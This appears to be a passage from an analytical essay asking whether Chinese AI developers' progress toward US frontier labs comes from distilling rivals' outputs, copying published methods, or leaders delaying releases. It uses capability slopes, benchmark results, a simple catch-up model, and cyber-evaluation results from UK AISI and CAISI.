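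The counts only partly match the slopes. In Epoch AI's September data, Moonshot gains 15.5 ECI points a year and DeepSeek 10.6, in the expected order. But Z.ai, which Anthropic did not name in its accusation, has the steepest line of the seven developers, at 16.4. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because Z.ai may have used other teacher models or escaped detection.

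Estimates of how much distillation helps vary widely. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably by less than the tenfold gap. Its best example is DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

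In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects the benefit of distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model (the teacher), to shrink. The teacher's answers are most useful early in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, and especially when a developer enters a new field. Much work remains after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. As developers expand this later work, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been used as a teacher for Kimi K3, which followed 37 days later.

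A follower that depends on a rival's answers should be weakest in skills for which the rival refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this test to cyber, where Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for attacks. K3's results fit the prediction well. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that ordinary users could hardly reach.

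scaling01 saw the same sign in GLM-5.2, which was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tests that Z.ai reported itself but only level with the older Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Narrow tuning to coding tests would explain that equally well, as scaling01 acknowledged.

Two other comparisons weaken the argument. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking test, but it was 16 points behind on program translation and 17 on abstract puzzles, which are ordinary requests that developers have no safety reason to block. And Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's new simulated attacks after about four and a half months, no longer than the usual lag of open models. Either Moonshot must have found another way to acquire most of those skills, or general coding ability from any source carries over to cyber.

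A sudden loss of access would be a better test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that it would set back independent companies more than large technology companies, because the large ones have plenty of their own data. If that is right, Moonshot's line should flatten more than Alibaba's after an effective block.

### Easier progress for followers

A follower can benefit from a leader without using its outputs, because the leader has shown what works. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

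Reaching an old level of performance also takes less compute every year. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a corrected score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the drop.

A simple way to express the advantage is to let a follower's pace depend on its distance from the leader:

follower's slope = a + k × gap

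Here a is the pace the follower could manage alone and k is the share of the gap it can close each year by copying. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, a is 8 and k is 1. A follower 12 points behind gains 20 points a year at first, but it gains less from copying as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 6 points the follower also gains 14 points a year, so the gap stays there and the follower never overtakes. Extending its early trend line would have wrongly predicted a crossover in two years.

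Cloutier and colleagues report that catch-up times halve from one benchmark era to the next, which would mean that k is rising. But the developers' ECI slopes give little support for a general advantage from being behind. In the September data, the four Chinese developers gain an average of 13.6 points a year and the three American ones 13.2. The Chinese developers differ from each other by nearly 6 points a year, so being behind is not enough to make a company improve quickly.

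Epoch AI also doubts that copying can offset a tenfold difference in compute. Even if a follower knew a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Leaders can also copy followers, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy the results.

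Copying rivals' methods and distilling their models' outputs produce nearly the same curve, so a developer's overall line can't be used to tell which one happened. The difference should appear in skills whose methods are public but where rivals block access to their models' outputs. A developer should have an unusually long lag in those skills if it relies on distillation, but not if it copies methods. K3's failure at code execution favours distillation, while K3.1 Pro's later results favour copying or independent work.

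### Models held back from release

A follower can also seem to catch up because the leader has stopped releasing its best models. scaling01 thought this was the most likely reason for K3's apparent success. In July 2026, the legal position of new frontier models was uncertain because of their abilities in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to wait. scaling01 also thought that more thorough safety testing by American companies could account for another month of delay.

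Only a change in the delay affects the slope, and the delay may have shortened over the long run. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, the delay until Fable 5's release was 114 days. If these two cases are typical of the leaders, the public record compresses about 3.5 years of progress into 3.2, which makes the leaders' lines about 9% too steep, the opposite of what a narrowing gap would require.

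Over a few months the effect can be much larger. If a leader that improves by 14 points a year delays its next release by three months, a follower improving at the same pace appears to gain 3.5 points on it, then loses that gain when the leader releases the model.

Holding models back may also slow the followers. Epoch AI points out that if leaders keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, followers have less to distil from. Followers that depend on distillation should then slow down some months after the leaders' public releases do, while those that rely on their own research should keep their pace.

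The leaders' next releases are consistent with scaling01's explanation but don't prove it. A delay at Anthropic would explain why Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the extended frontier line, but so would faster research or more compute. Knowing when Anthropic finished training the model would help distinguish between these explanations, but developers rarely publish such dates.
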